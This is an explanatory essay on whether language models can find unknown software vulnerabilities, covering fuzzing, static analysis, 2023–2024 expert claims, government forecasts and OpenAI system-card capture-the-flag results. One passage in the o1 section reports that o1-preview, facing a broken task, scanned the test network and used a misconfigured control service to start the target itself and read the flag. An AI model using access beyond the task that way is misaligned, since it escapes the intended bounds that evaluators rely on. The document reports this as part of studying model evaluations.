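# Could Language Models Find Unknown Software Vulnerabilities? The Claims of 2023 and 2024 and What Followed

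## What a zero-day is, and how the claims are scored

Large programs contain mistakes, and some let an attacker read private data, crash a service or take over a machine. The people who look for these flaws work for software companies, universities, governments and criminal groups, and many work for themselves. Since chatbots built on language models came into wide use in late 2022, they have argued over whether language models could do part of their job. In 2023 and 2024, many security practitioners, researchers and AI developers said that the models could find only known or trivial bugs, while others expected them to find new ones soon. The labels "skeptic" and "enthusiast" fit statements better than people, since one person can make both kinds of statement in a single blog post.

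Public counterexamples began to appear in November 2024, when Google announced that a language model had found an unknown flaw in the database engine SQLite. In 2025 a researcher used OpenAI's model o3 to find one in the Linux kernel. Whether these finds proved the skeptics wrong depends on what the skeptics had claimed, because "language models cannot find novel zero-days" can mean at least four things.

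### Vulnerabilities, zero-days and CVE numbers

A vulnerability is a software bug that an attacker could use to break security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, one of them as broad as "the inability to withstand adversity". The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) are stricter, requiring a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Behavior without any security impact does not count, so a crash is a bug but only sometimes a vulnerability. A bug that lets a stranger crash a server over the internet is a vulnerability because every other user loses the service, but one that only lets a user crash his own calculator is not. Automated tools mostly produce crashes, so someone has to judge repeatedly which ones are vulnerabilities.

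A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists. The name refers to the maintainers having had zero days to prepare one. Sources define the term differently. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research institute RAND, counted any flaw without a publicly released patch. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review, count only flaws that attackers used before a public patch existed, of which they found 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. On Google's definition, the SQLite flaw was never a zero-day, because the developers repaired it before anyone could attack it. The same would be true of nearly every flaw that researchers report privately. For an argument about discovery, the useful test is whether the maintainers already knew about the flaw.

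A one-day is a disclosed vulnerability that some users have not yet patched. Charrier and colleagues call it an "n-day". Attacking a one-day differs from finding a zero-day because the disclosure or the fix shows where the mistake is, while someone looking for a zero-day starts without knowing whether there is a mistake.

A CVE number is the catalog number of a publicly disclosed vulnerability. Organizations authorized by the CVE Program, many of them software makers, assign the numbers and should do so whether or not a fix exists. The rules for assigning CVE numbers make their count a rough measure of what a model has found. An assigner who cannot reach a clear decision should lean toward assigning a number, so a flaw can have one without being serious. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one number. Flaws planted for teaching or research get none, and an assigner may withdraw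 a number after concluding that no vulnerability exists.

The zero-days that Ablon and Bogart studied stayed hidden for 6.9 years on average, The Intercept (2017) reported. About a quarter lasted a decade or longer, and another quarter lasted less than 18 months. Severe flaws did not come to light faster than minor ones. The sample included only flaws for which somebody had built a working attack, so it may not represent other flaws. Still, it shows that important software can contain a usable flaw for years while many capable people work on it.

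### How people found bugs before language models

The oldest method is the manual audit. A person reads the source code, or reconstructs the logic of the compiled program if the source is secret, and looks for assumptions by the programmer that an attacker can violate. An auditor can catch a mistake that fits no known pattern, such as a permission check that comes one step too late, but cannot read millions of lines attentively. Even so, *Project Naptime* (Glazunov and Brand, 2024) reports that much of the work of Project Zero, Google's team of zero-day hunters, still relied on manual audits and reverse engineering.

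Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it crash. A modern fuzzer starts from valid samples, changes them at random, and tracks which parts of the code each input runs. It keeps the inputs that reach new code and changes those further, which takes it deeper into the program. Google runs a free service, OSS-Fuzz, that does this continuously for open-source projects. According to Google (2017), it often caught a new bug within hours of the faulty change, and it found some logic errors as well as the usual memory errors (a program reading or writing memory it should not touch). Gaynor recounts in *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* that these two image-processing programs, both already widely fuzzed and audited, yielded more than 425 security issues after he and a colleague added them to OSS-Fuzz.

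Most of the bugs that fuzzing misses are in code that it never reaches properly. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes GStreamer, a multimedia framework in which a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities after seven years of continuous fuzzing. GStreamer had two active fuzzers, which exercised about 19% of its code, while the cryptographic library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers. In another case, the flaw was in a component that the main program loaded by default but that nobody had included in the fuzzing. Fuzzing can also miss bugs in code it does reach, because a line can run thousands of times without ever meeting the one value that breaks it. Fuzzers also tend to miss bugs that need enormous inputs, because they cap input size, and bugs that take seconds or hours to develop, because they usually allow each run only a few milliseconds.

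Static analysis tools search source code for faults by applying rules, without running the code. Simple tools match suspicious patterns, while more elaborate ones follow data through the program, for instance to see whether text from an outside user can reach a database command unchecked. These tools can cover an entire code base, including parts that no test runs, but they find only what their rules describe. Earlier studies summarized in *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) found that most of the defects these tools miss in practice either match no existing rule or depend on the program's particular purpose. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 security analyzers and found that only 11.8% were claimed to have detected at least one exploitable flaw.

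The tools also raise many false positives, reports of vulnerabilities that do not exist. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran versions of three analyzers, CodeQL, Infer and Semgrep, on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code, half containing a known vulnerability and half taken at the point of its repair, to test whether the vulnerable snapshots drew more alerts. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect separation, the tools scored between 0.495 and 0.526. The test is harsh, since it counted any alert in the affected files, and a file with one repaired flaw may well contain others. But a developer who reads the alerts faces much the same difficulty, because the number of alerts is almost no guide to whether the code is safe.

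Variant analysis starts from a fixed bug and looks for similar ones left unfixed. A programmer may have made the same mistake twice, or the fix may have blocked only one of several ways to trigger the bug. Starting from a known bug gives the search a good starting point but narrows it, so the method is weak at finding mistakes unlike any already fixed. When Google Project Zero announced the SQLite find, it gave two reasons for using a language model for variant analysis: fuzzing was not catching variants, which attackers kept exploiting, and a known bug removes much of the ambiguity of an open-ended search.

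All of these methods can miss the same simple bug. Ormandy (2021), then at Project Zero, found a flaw in the cryptographic library that Mozilla maintains for Firefox and other programs. The code copied a digital signature into a fixed-size space without checking that it fitted. The flaw had been exploitable since 2012, even though Mozilla had a strong security team, the library had been in OSS-Fuzz almost since that service began, and a commercial static analyzer had monitored it since 2008. Ormandy traced the failure to ordinary causes. The fuzzers tested each component separately, so none passed a strange key from the code that read it to the code that used it. Their inputs were capped at 10,000 bytes. The coverage figures combined all the fuzzers, so the vulnerable code looked thoroughly tested even though the fuzzers that reached it could never have produced the input needed to trigger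 the bug. He saw no reason why even basic fuzzing could not have found it years earlier.

Existing tools may be capable of finding a bug without having found it, and much of the dispute over language models is about this distinction.

### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a neural network that its developers train on very large amounts of text, including program code, to predict what comes next. Further training makes it follow instructions. On its own, it only takes in and produces text, so it can claim that a function has a memory error after reading the source, but it cannot check. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a debugger or a code browser. Google Project Zero's agent read a recent change to the program, guessed what might be wrong nearby, wrote a test, ran it, read the error message and tried again. The harness is the software around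 the model that supplies the tools, the context and the repeated attempts. (Fuzzing specialists also use "harness" for something unrelated, the small program that feeds inputs to the code under test.) Elicitation is the effort people put into prompts, tools and attempts to draw out what a model can do. A single confirmed find is strong evidence that models can find unknown vulnerabilities, but a failed test is only weak evidence that they cannot, because it covers one model in one harness with one budget.

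### Four readings of one claim

The plainest reading of the claim that language models cannot find novel zero-days is that (1) they find no unknown bugs at all. One confirmed find by a model in real software disproves this, however minor the flaw or obscure the program. The only hard question is when to credit the model. If a model writes the test program and a conventional fuzzer then triggers the bug, enthusiasts will count the find, but skeptics may not.

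A more careful speaker means that (2) language models find only shallow bugs that existing tools also find. The weak version of this claim compares the model with what the tools had already found, so a flaw that survived years of fuzzing is enough to refute it. The strong version compares the model with what the tools could have found if set up well. Ormandy's bug would have counted as deep under the weak version but shallow under the strong one. The strong version is hard to refute, because after any discovery one can usually describe a fuzzer that would have made it. It is still worth taking seriously, since Google Project Zero itself judged in 2024 that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as its agent.

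Others concede that language models find small bugs and mean that (3) they find no serious bug in widely used, heavily tested software. "Serious" should mean that an attacker gains more than a crash, and "widely used" is seldom in doubt. "Heavily tested" is harder to judge, and should depend on whether the testing reached the code in question. GStreamer, for example, spent seven years in a fuzzing service while four fifths of its code went unexercised.

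Finally, the claim may be the practical one that (4) language models do not find such bugs reliably or cheaply enough to matter. No single discovery or failure can settle this, and a famous example proves less here than it does for the other readings. Testing the claim requires rates: how many attempts and how much money each confirmed flaw takes, how many false positives a maintainer must read to reach a real one, and how these figures compare with those for a fuzzer or a human auditor on the same code. Many working security people probably cared most about this reading.

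### The scoring rule

The tense of a claim matters under all four readings. A discovery two years later refutes the forecast "Models will not do this" but not the present-tense claim "Models cannot do this." Speakers often mix the two. In *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities*, a blog post of 5 November 2024, the security writer Schneier (2024) wrote, "The AIs aren't very good at it yet, but they're getting better." The first half is a present-tense claim about quality, closest to reading 4, and the second suggests further progress. Schneier then added a note that Google's model had just discovered an exploitable zero-day. The note did not contradict him, because a tool that is not very good can still find a vulnerability.

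For each statement, then, the record has seven entries:

- the date
- the speaker
- the reading
- the tense
- whether the statement was true when the speaker made it
- the reversal, meaning the first documented public counterexample under the stated reading
- the time elapsed between statement and reversal

For a present-tense claim, the elapsed time shows how long the claim remained true, while for a forecast it shows how long the error took to become apparent. An open-ended forecast remains unresolved until a counterexample appears. A forecast with a deadline is scored at the deadline, or earlier if events settle it.

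Google's team found the SQLite flaw in early October 2024 and announced it in November, so anyone who denied in late October that such a discovery had been made was wrong but had no way of knowing it. Companies and governments may also hold discoveries that they never publish. A reversal date is therefore the latest date by which a claim had failed, and the claim may have failed earlier.

Suppose a consultant told a conference in March 2024, "Language models cannot find novel zero-days." Even with the speaker, date and tense fixed, the claim could still be scored as either true or false.

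| Reading | Reversal | Verdict on the invented statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No unknown bug at all | SQLite, November 2024, at the latest | Out of date within eight months; possibly false already, if a find by a model and a fuzzer together counts |
| 2. Only shallow bugs that existing tools also find | SQLite, if the test is what the tools had found; disputed, if it is what they could have found | Out of date within eight months, or still arguable then |
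| 3. No serious bug in widely used, heavily tested software | SQLite; or the Linux kernel in 2025, for those who discount a flaw caught before release | Out of date within eight months, or not until 2025 |
| 4. Not reliably or cheaply enough to matter | No single find can serve | Still standing in November 2024; later verdicts depend on costs and error rates |

If the consultant had said "will never find" instead, the entries for time would stay the same, but the judgment would be harsher because readings 1 to 3 would then be failed predictions. An enthusiast who promised in the same month that models would replace human auditors by the end of 2024 would also have been wrong, despite the SQLite find.

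## What practitioners and governments said in 2023 and 2024

Security firms, AI companies and a British government agency published doubts in 2023 and 2024, though only some of them had run tests. They were more careful than the invented consultant. They wrote about the models then on sale, the number of false positives, or what attackers were actually doing, and none claimed that a model could never find an unknown flaw.

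### ChatGPT and Codex as code reviewers

On 9 February 2023, Chris Anley of the security consultancy NCC Group advised readers not to use ChatGPT to review code for security, because "it doesn't really work". Anley (2023), in *Security Code Review With ChatGPT*, took his examples from a deliberately vulnerable web application made for teaching. The application includes several versions of the same code, ranging from one with an obvious command injection flaw to one that is safe. In command injection, a program passes a user's text to the operating system without proper checks, so the user can add their own commands.

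ChatGPT caught the obvious flaw, but listed it twice under different names and added a problem that the code gave no evidence of. Anley found its review of a partly protected version useful. It listed four vulnerabilities in the safe version, all of which he judged to be false positives. He then cut the example down to two variants of a few lines each. One passed the user's text to the operating system and the other first replaced it with a fixed letter, but ChatGPT gave much the same warning for both. Anley argued that it did not review code and only produced the kind of text that usually follows such code.

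But the results depended on the question. When Anley showed ChatGPT two versions of the code side by side and asked how their security differed, he rated the answers very highly. His main prompt asked for "the security vulnerabilities" in the code, which implies that there are some. But in the shortest example he asked for "any" and still got a false positive.

Several of his objections were specific to that year's product. ChatGPT could handle only 4,096 tokens (short chunks of text) of input and output combined, which pasted code uses up quickly, and the reviewer had to send what might be a client's confidential code to an outside company. He also pointed out that his examples were the best case, because rule-based tools catch such flaws at once, whereas many real flaws involve concepts specific to one code base and are spread over many routines. His broadest remark, that the model had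 no understanding and only reproduced statistical correlations, would apply to later models too. But he called the work a quick experiment that readers should not take too seriously, and it supports a claim about one chatbot at that time, under reading 4. According to SoS-VO's *ChatGPT 'Not a Reliable' Tool for Detecting Vulnerabilities in Developed Code*, an NCC Group whitepaper similarly concluded that nobody should rely on ChatGPT to find vulnerabilities without an expert checking its output.

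The security firm Trail of Bits made a more thorough attempt, spending four months trying to build Codex, OpenAI's model for programming, into its audits of smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. It published its results on 22 March 2023 as *Codex (and GPT-4) can’t beat humans on smart contract audits*. Its staff first found that, with enough work on the prompts, Codex could find flaws that human auditors had already reported in certain open-source contracts. They then automated the questions and moved to larger programs, where the results got worse.

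One set of tests checked whether anyone could change a contract's registered owner. The tuned prompt passed six tests on seven programs of under 50 lines. On eight programs of over 300 lines, it flagged 15 possible changes of ownership, four of them false. Small edits to the original short programs usually made it fail. Another set covered integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space that stores it. Codex identified 10 of 11 small examples with one false positive, but on five larger contracts it gave 12 warnings, six of them false. In four of those six, it had invented something or ignored its instructions.

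Codex could also describe re-entrancy, a flaw in which outside code calls back into a contract before the contract has finished its work, but it did not reliably recognize the flaw in a program. Comments and variable names misled it. The team then tried using Codex to filter out false positives from Slither, a static analyzer for smart contracts, but this also failed because Codex tended to answer yes to any question.

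An auditor might tolerate a tool whose alarms are wrong between a quarter and half of the time. Trail of Bits objected that nobody could predict when Codex would fail, and that good analyzers for this language already existed. The firm thought imperfect analysis could be much better than none for a language without such tools. "Not yet ready" is therefore a claim under reading 4, relative to a strong alternative. The firm did not present its work as scientific research. It noted that some of the small tests may have been in Codex's training data, which would inflate the early results. It also conceded that it might have been "one or two prompts away" from success.

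The team had much less evidence on GPT-4, because OpenAI had released it only a few days before. It ran some of its experiments in the chat window and found GPT-4 considerably better than GPT-3.5, but worse than Codex at a few things, including overflow. Neither Codex nor GPT-4 passed a test that the firm sometimes used in hiring, though GPT-4 did better. Despite the post's skeptical title, Trail of Bits wrote that the next generation of models might become capable assistants to auditors if progress continued, which was one of the earlier optimistic forecasts by people who had tried the technology on real audit work.

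Wakabayashi, Wegener and colleagues at OpenZeppelin, another smart-contract security company, gave GPT-4 a series of training puzzles with planted flaws. When one puzzle required draining a contract's balance, GPT-4 answered that this was impossible. The team concluded that GPT-4 could not replace a human audit but could find flaws "very similar to the issues it has seen already". This comes close to reading 2, except that it compares the flaws with the model's training data and not with what existing tools find. It also implies that GPT-4 could find unknown vulnerabilities, since a new instance of a familiar mistake is still an unknown vulnerability. Variant analysis looks only for such instances.

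### The hackers in Bugcrowd's survey

Bugcrowd runs a platform where organizations pay freelance hackers to look for flaws in their systems. For *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2023), it surveyed 1,000 of them, and 72% did not believe AI would ever replicate their human creativity. Their view is a forecast with no deadline, and it fits none of the four readings. The question was about creativity, not finding bugs, so a hacker could expect AI to find thousands of unknown flaws and still answer no.

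Another question was closer to capability and asked whether generative AI outperforms hackers. Of the respondents, 21% thought it already did, 34% thought it would within five years, and 45% thought it never would. A majority of 55% therefore thought AI already outperformed hackers or would within five years. Bugcrowd's press release, *Hackers Say Generative AI Unlikely to Replace Human Cybersecurity Skills* (2023), mentioned the 55%, but its headline and opening sentence were about the 72%.

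The 21% who said AI already outperformed hackers were almost certainly wrong in July 2023 if "outperform" meant finding vulnerabilities in real software, given what Trail of Bits had found in March. The 34% predicted that it would happen by July 2028. The 45% said it would never happen, and no single discovery can refute that forecast, because a model that finds one unknown flaw has not outperformed the people who find them for a living. When Bugcrowd asked a similar question three years earlier, 78% expected hackers to stay ahead for the next ten years. The share of doubters seems to have fallen, though the earlier forecast covered only ten years.

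Bugcrowd printed the same three percentages in a second chart, on whether generative AI raises the value of hacking, but reported elsewhere that 91% of respondents thought it did or would. The mistake is probably in the second chart, because the running text and the press release both confirm the figures on outperforming.

Of the respondents, 64% used generative AI in their hacking workflow, and identifying vulnerabilities was among the uses they named, at 36%. Bugcrowd also interviewed a few of its most successful hackers. Nerdwell, who has worked in security for two decades, argued that AI is good at applying known solutions to known problems, while humans seek out novelty. He did not expect AI to replace humans for a long time, if ever. OrwaGodfather used AI mainly to save time on writing reports and was sure that it would not replace him. All these hackers earn money from work that AI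 might take over, and Bugcrowd sells that work, which is a reason to discount the creativity figure somewhat.

Hackers' opinions had hardly changed in a later Bugcrowd survey of 1,300 hackers, covered in BetaNews' *Over 80 percent of hackers believe the AI threat landscape is moving*. The share using generative AI had risen to 77%, but only 22% thought AI outperformed hackers, up from 21%, and only 30% thought it could replicate human creativity, up from 28%.

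### What Microsoft and OpenAI saw attackers do

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed the accounts of five hacking groups with ties to the governments of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reported that neither company had yet observed "particularly novel or unique" attack techniques that relied on AI. The groups had asked for translations, help with scripts, drafts of deceptive emails and background on satellites, radar and think tanks.

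One of Microsoft's labels for this activity was "LLM-assisted vulnerability research". Its example was a North Korean group that had used a language model to understand publicly known vulnerabilities, including one in a Windows diagnostic tool, rather than to search for unknown ones. The group could have found information about these vulnerabilities through a search engine.

Microsoft's sentence is about observed use by known groups, on accounts that the two companies could monitor. It doesn't cover groups that ran open models on their own machines, or what the same models could have done for more skilled users. OpenAI went further on the same day, claiming in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that GPT-4 offered attackers only limited, incremental capabilities beyond what they could get from public tools without AI. The claim covered only what GPT-4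 could do at the time, and it rested on earlier tests that OpenAI had run with outside security experts.

Statements about how attackers use models can stay true long after a claim about what models can do has proved false, so they are not evidence that models cannot find zero-days. In October 2025, eleven months after Google announced the SQLite find, OpenAI still had no evidence that attackers were using its models to produce novel offensive capabilities, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that he had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in the cases the company disrupted, WPTV's *Evolution not revolution* reported. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) described attackers who typically combined AI with traditional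 tools such as websites and social media accounts.

### The British forecast and its revision

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on 24 January 2024. The report is the nearest thing to a proper forecast from this period. It looks two years ahead and uses terms such as "unlikely" and "almost certainly", each of which corresponds to a fixed range of probabilities in UK intelligence assessments. It draws partly on classified intelligence and reports no test of any model, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

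The NCSC was almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks by 2026, mainly through better deception and reconnaissance. It expected much less in vulnerability research, where AI was likely to make existing techniques more efficient but the work would still depend on human experts in the near term. It was highly likely that only attackers who were already capable would benefit. The agency considered "more advanced uses" of AI in attacks unlikely before 2025. In its table of expected gains, the best-resourced states had a "realistic possibility" of better malware and exploits, organized criminals would gain minimally, and novices would gain moderately from a low base. Lindy Cameron, then head of the agency, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary", according to DailyAI's *The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns of AI cyber threats*.

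The SQLite find came before the 2025 deadline, but it does not refute NCSC's assessment. NCSC was forecasting what attackers would do, while Google was looking for flaws in order to report them. Google's team also consisted of expert bug hunters who had built their own harness, which is the kind of human expertise NCSC said the field would still rely on. NCSC called advanced uses "unlikely" without ruling them out, and it never listed the uses it meant. The whole assessment also assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI, which NCSC warned could matter greatly for the development of zero-day exploits.

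NCSC published the successor, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. In 2024 it had expected AI to help attackers primarily with social engineering (deceiving people). Now it judged that the most significant development would highly likely come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development. It also judged that AI would highly likely improve the discovery of zero-days up to 2027, but only for skilled groups able to adapt a model or build their own. The new report no longer assumes that a breakthrough will not happen, and it includes the sentence "Technical surprise is likely."

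NCSC still expected attackers to refine existing methods rather than invent new ones, and it thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. It did not say what evidence had changed its mind about vulnerability research, but the SQLite find, public for six months by then, gave it at least one public reason. NCSC moved the topic from the margin to the top of its list in sixteen months, which is fast for an intelligence body. That revision is probably better evidence of how quickly expert opinion shifted than any single quotation from either year.

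### Short remarks, headlines and optimists

In *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2024) wrote on 17 June, "The LLMs aren't finding new vulnerabilities." Taken alone, this is a sweeping present-tense claim under reading 1. In context, it describes the results of one paper, in which teams of agents attacked flaws that were absent from the models' training data but that other people had already found. The paper called these flaws zero-days, a usage that some of Schneier's readers disputed in the comments. He also asked readers to imagine such a system together with another AI that did find new vulnerabilities, which suggests he did not think it impossible for an AI to find them.

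That April, subscribers to Dailydave, a mailing list for security researchers, discussed Chris Rohlf's critique of a study in which agents exploited known flaws. Koshy (2024), who had recommended the critique to the list, added that with current AI "we're in the Hindenburg" era, a reference to the airship that burned in 1937. He reported no test, and the metaphor can't be scored as right or wrong. He was replying to someone who expected the people who patch software to lose the race against those who exploit it, which he thought was probably a separate issue.

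The same study led to ITPro's article *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*. Yuval Wollman of the security firm CyberProof, the executive it interviewed, was less definite than the headline. He had seen a steep rise in discussion of ChatGPT among criminals, but when asked whether it was producing more effective attacks, he answered "Not yet". He thought it was too soon to tell what the longer-term effect would be. He too was speaking about criminals' use of AI and reported no tests.

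Optimistic forecasts from named speakers were usually as vague as the skeptical ones. Schneier, who had been writing about automatic discovery since at least 2018, told readers in the November 2024 post quoted earlier to expect many developments over the next few years. He imagined development tools that remove every easily findable vulnerability before a program ships, which he called a reasonable extrapolation, though "we're not even remotely there yet". He had not tested anything himself and relied on ZeroPath's account of its own method. The company claimed that since July 2024 it had combined program analysis with AI agents to find many critical vulnerabilities in working systems, including some of a kind that static analysis tools were poorly equipped to find.

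If ZeroPath's list is correct, models were helping to find unknown flaws in real software months before the SQLite announcement, although the program analysis also contributed. According to ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*, Google acknowledged that AI tools had already found other kinds of vulnerability and claimed a first only for an exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. Despite reporting a success, ITPro told readers in the headline not to expect game-changing AI bug hunting tools "any time soon", a forecast under reading 4.

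The table below scores the main statements by the rule set out earlier.

| Date and speaker | Claim | Reading and tense | True when made? | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023, Anley | ChatGPT does not work for security code review | 4, present | Yes, on a quick test | No single find can serve |
| March 2023, Trail of Bits | Codex and GPT-4 are not ready for audits | 4, present | Yes for Codex; little evidence on GPT-4 | No single find can serve |
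| July 2023, 72% in Bugcrowd | AI will never replicate hackers' creativity | None of the four, forecast | Unscorable as worded | None possible without an agreed test |
| July 2023, 34% in Bugcrowd | AI will outperform hackers within five years | Denial of 4, forecast | Due by July 2028 | Not applicable before then |
| January 2024, NCSC | Advanced uses in attacks are unlikely before 2025 | Use by attackers, forecast | A probability, which one case cannot settle | SQLite does not count, since Google was defending |
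| February 2024, Microsoft | No particularly novel AI-enabled techniques seen | Use by attackers, present | Yes, as far as the companies could see | Researchers' finds do not count |
| February 2024, OpenAI | GPT-4 adds only limited, incremental capabilities | 4, present, one model | Plausible, on OpenAI's own tests | Finds by later models do not count |
| June 2024, Schneier | Language models are not finding new vulnerabilities | 1 if quoted alone, present | True of the paper he discussed | As a general claim, SQLite, within five months |

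Only the last row shows a clear reversal, and only if the sentence is read out of context. But the sample is skewed, because people repeat memorable statements and forget modest ones. Researchers had little reason to publish if they tried a model in 2023 and got nothing useful, or if they privately expected some progress on some kinds of bug. Flat denials on conference stages or social media may have been common but left no dated text. Of these sources, only Bugcrowd's survey counted opinions, and its respondents sell their skill at finding bugs.

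## What the developers' system cards reported

Few of the people who made claims in 2023 and 2024 had tested a model at length. The companies that built the models tested them before release and published some of the results in safety reports called system cards. OpenAI's cards cover the period from GPT-4 to 2026. OpenAI chose the tests, ran most of them and judged the results itself. Its plainest statement about unknown vulnerabilities is in the GPT-4 card.

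### GPT-4 against existing tools

For OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, outside security experts tested whether the model could help to find, assess and exploit vulnerabilities. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code fitted in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It did poorly at building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "less effective than existing tools" for complex work such as identifying novel vulnerabilities, because of its limited context window and its tendency to make things up.

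OpenAI didn't name the tools or give the number of programs, attempts or errors, so nobody outside the company can check the comparison. The card's one worked example is a short piece of web server code, with a prompt asking GPT-4 to list any vulnerabilities or answer "none". GPT-4 listed five, three of them textbook flaws, such as a database query built from unchecked user input. The other two, missing error handling and an unencrypted connection, are closer to general advice. The card has no example with safe code, where ChatGPT had failed in Anley's test a month earlier.

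Still, the sentence about existing tools is a claim about capability. It describes one model in the present tense and comes closest to reading 4, so refuting it would have required a test in which GPT-4 beat the fuzzers or analyzers on the same code. A single discovery would not have been enough. The claim was probably true, since Trail of Bits got similar results from its audit experiments in the same month.

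### A risk scale that left discovery out

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set four risk levels for cybersecurity. At Low, a model helps attackers only with work other than programming, such as translation. At Medium, it makes skilled attackers much more productive, for instance by more than halving the time they need to turn a known exploit into an attack. At High, a model with tools can find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help. At Critical, it can do this for zero-days of every severity "across all software projects", or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was Medium or lower.

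OpenAI explained the Low level with the sentence "We exclude vulnerability discovery", reasoning that identifying a flaw causes much less harm than building an exploit and using it against someone. So a model could find many unknown bugs and still rate Low, as long as it was bad at exploiting them. A Low rating concerns a threshold, not readings 1 to 3, so no discovery can reverse it.

### What a capture-the-flag score measures

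From 2024 OpenAI's main evidence for these ratings was a set of capture-the-flag tasks. In these tasks, the organizers of a hacking contest build a small program or website with a deliberate flaw and hide a line of text, the flag, behind it, and anyone who produces the text has solved the task. For the *GPT-4o System Card*, published on 8 August 2024, OpenAI used 172 such tasks from high-school, college and professional contests. GPT-4o worked on a Linux machine with security tools installed and had ten attempts at each task, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. OpenAI rated it Low. For later cards OpenAI allowed twelve attempts and changed the tasks and the method, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

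| Model and date of the card | High-school tasks solved | College tasks solved | Professional tasks solved | OpenAI's cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| o1-preview, near-final version, September 2024 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% | Low |
| o1-preview, final version, September 2024 | 43% | 0% | 7.3% | Low |
| o1-preview, scored again in December 2024 | 50% | 25% | 16% | Low |
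| o1, December 2024 | 46% | 13% | 13% | Low |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 80% | 55% | 41% | Below High |
| o3, April 2025 | 89% | 68% | 59% | Below High |

A task counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of ten or twelve attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in twelve attempts. This is a fair way to score a contest, because a computer can check each flag and wrong answers carry no penalty. Real software has no flag to check against, so a model that is right once in twelve attempts leaves the maintainer with eleven false reports to read, unless its harness can check them first, for instance by making the program crash.

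A contestant also knows that the few files provided contain a flaw that a person can exploit in the time the contest allows. Someone searching an operating system or a browser has millions of lines of code, most of them harmless, and has to decide where to look and when to give up. Some of the contest tasks, such as the cryptography puzzles, have little to do with reading source code.

But the scores can also understate what a model can do. A model that spots the flaw but can't write the exploit gets no credit, and neither does one that struggles with the tools. GPT-4o often began with a reasonable plan but stuck to it after the plan had failed, or filled its context window by printing large files. A model with a low score may therefore still be useful for finding bugs by reading code. Even a high score doesn't show that a model can find them in a large code base.

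### o1-preview and o1

On 12 September, OpenAI (2024) published its card for o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, models trained to reason at length before answering. Both solved some professional tasks but no college tasks, partly, according to OpenAI, because the professional set was larger and more varied. Most of the solutions were shortcuts that the contest organizers had not foreseen. In one sense, finding these shortcuts is closer to real vulnerability research than following the intended path, since nobody had planted them.

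In one task, a bug in OpenAI's testing system kept the target from starting. A version of o1-preview without the final safety training scanned the network and found a misconfigured service that controlled the programs on the test machine. It used the service to start its own copy of the target and read the flag from the log. Because the model never used the planted flaw, getting the flag was not evidence of the skill the task was meant to test. The model did find a real mistake that nobody had planted, but it was an error in how OpenAI had set up its machines rather than a bug in a program, so it does not count against reading 1.

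OpenAI concluded that neither model improved real-world *exploitation* enough to reach Medium. It came to the same conclusion about o1 on 5 December 2024, a month after Google announced the SQLite find. The two announcements are consistent, because the rating did not cover discovery. In its *o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI also rated the next model in the series Low for cybersecurity, though Medium overall.

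The December card also gave new scores for o1-preview, whose success rate had risen from 0% to 25% on college tasks and from 7.3% to 16% on professional tasks. OpenAI called the difference slight and attributed it to an updated method, but the rise on college tasks was large, and it shows how much a score depends on how the testers run the model. OpenAI now told readers to treat its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs or other tools could reveal more capability than its tests had.

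### The institutes' test of o1

The British and American governments had each set up an AI safety institute to test new models, and both institutes tested o1 before its release, using separate sets of tasks (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The US institute used Cybench, a public collection of 40 tasks from four professional-level contests, and gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 messages. o1 solved 45% of the tasks at least once, and the best of the other models tested solved 35%. o1 solved every task that any of the others solved and three more, all cryptography puzzles. Those three tasks show progress in a skill that has little to do with finding a memory error in a large C program.

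Each Cybench task lists how long the fastest human team took to solve it. None of the five models solved any of the 16 tasks that took the fastest team more than 75 minutes. Extra attempts helped less than the formula above might suggest, because o1 solved many tasks nearly every time and most of the others never. Its average success rate on a single attempt was already 34.5%.

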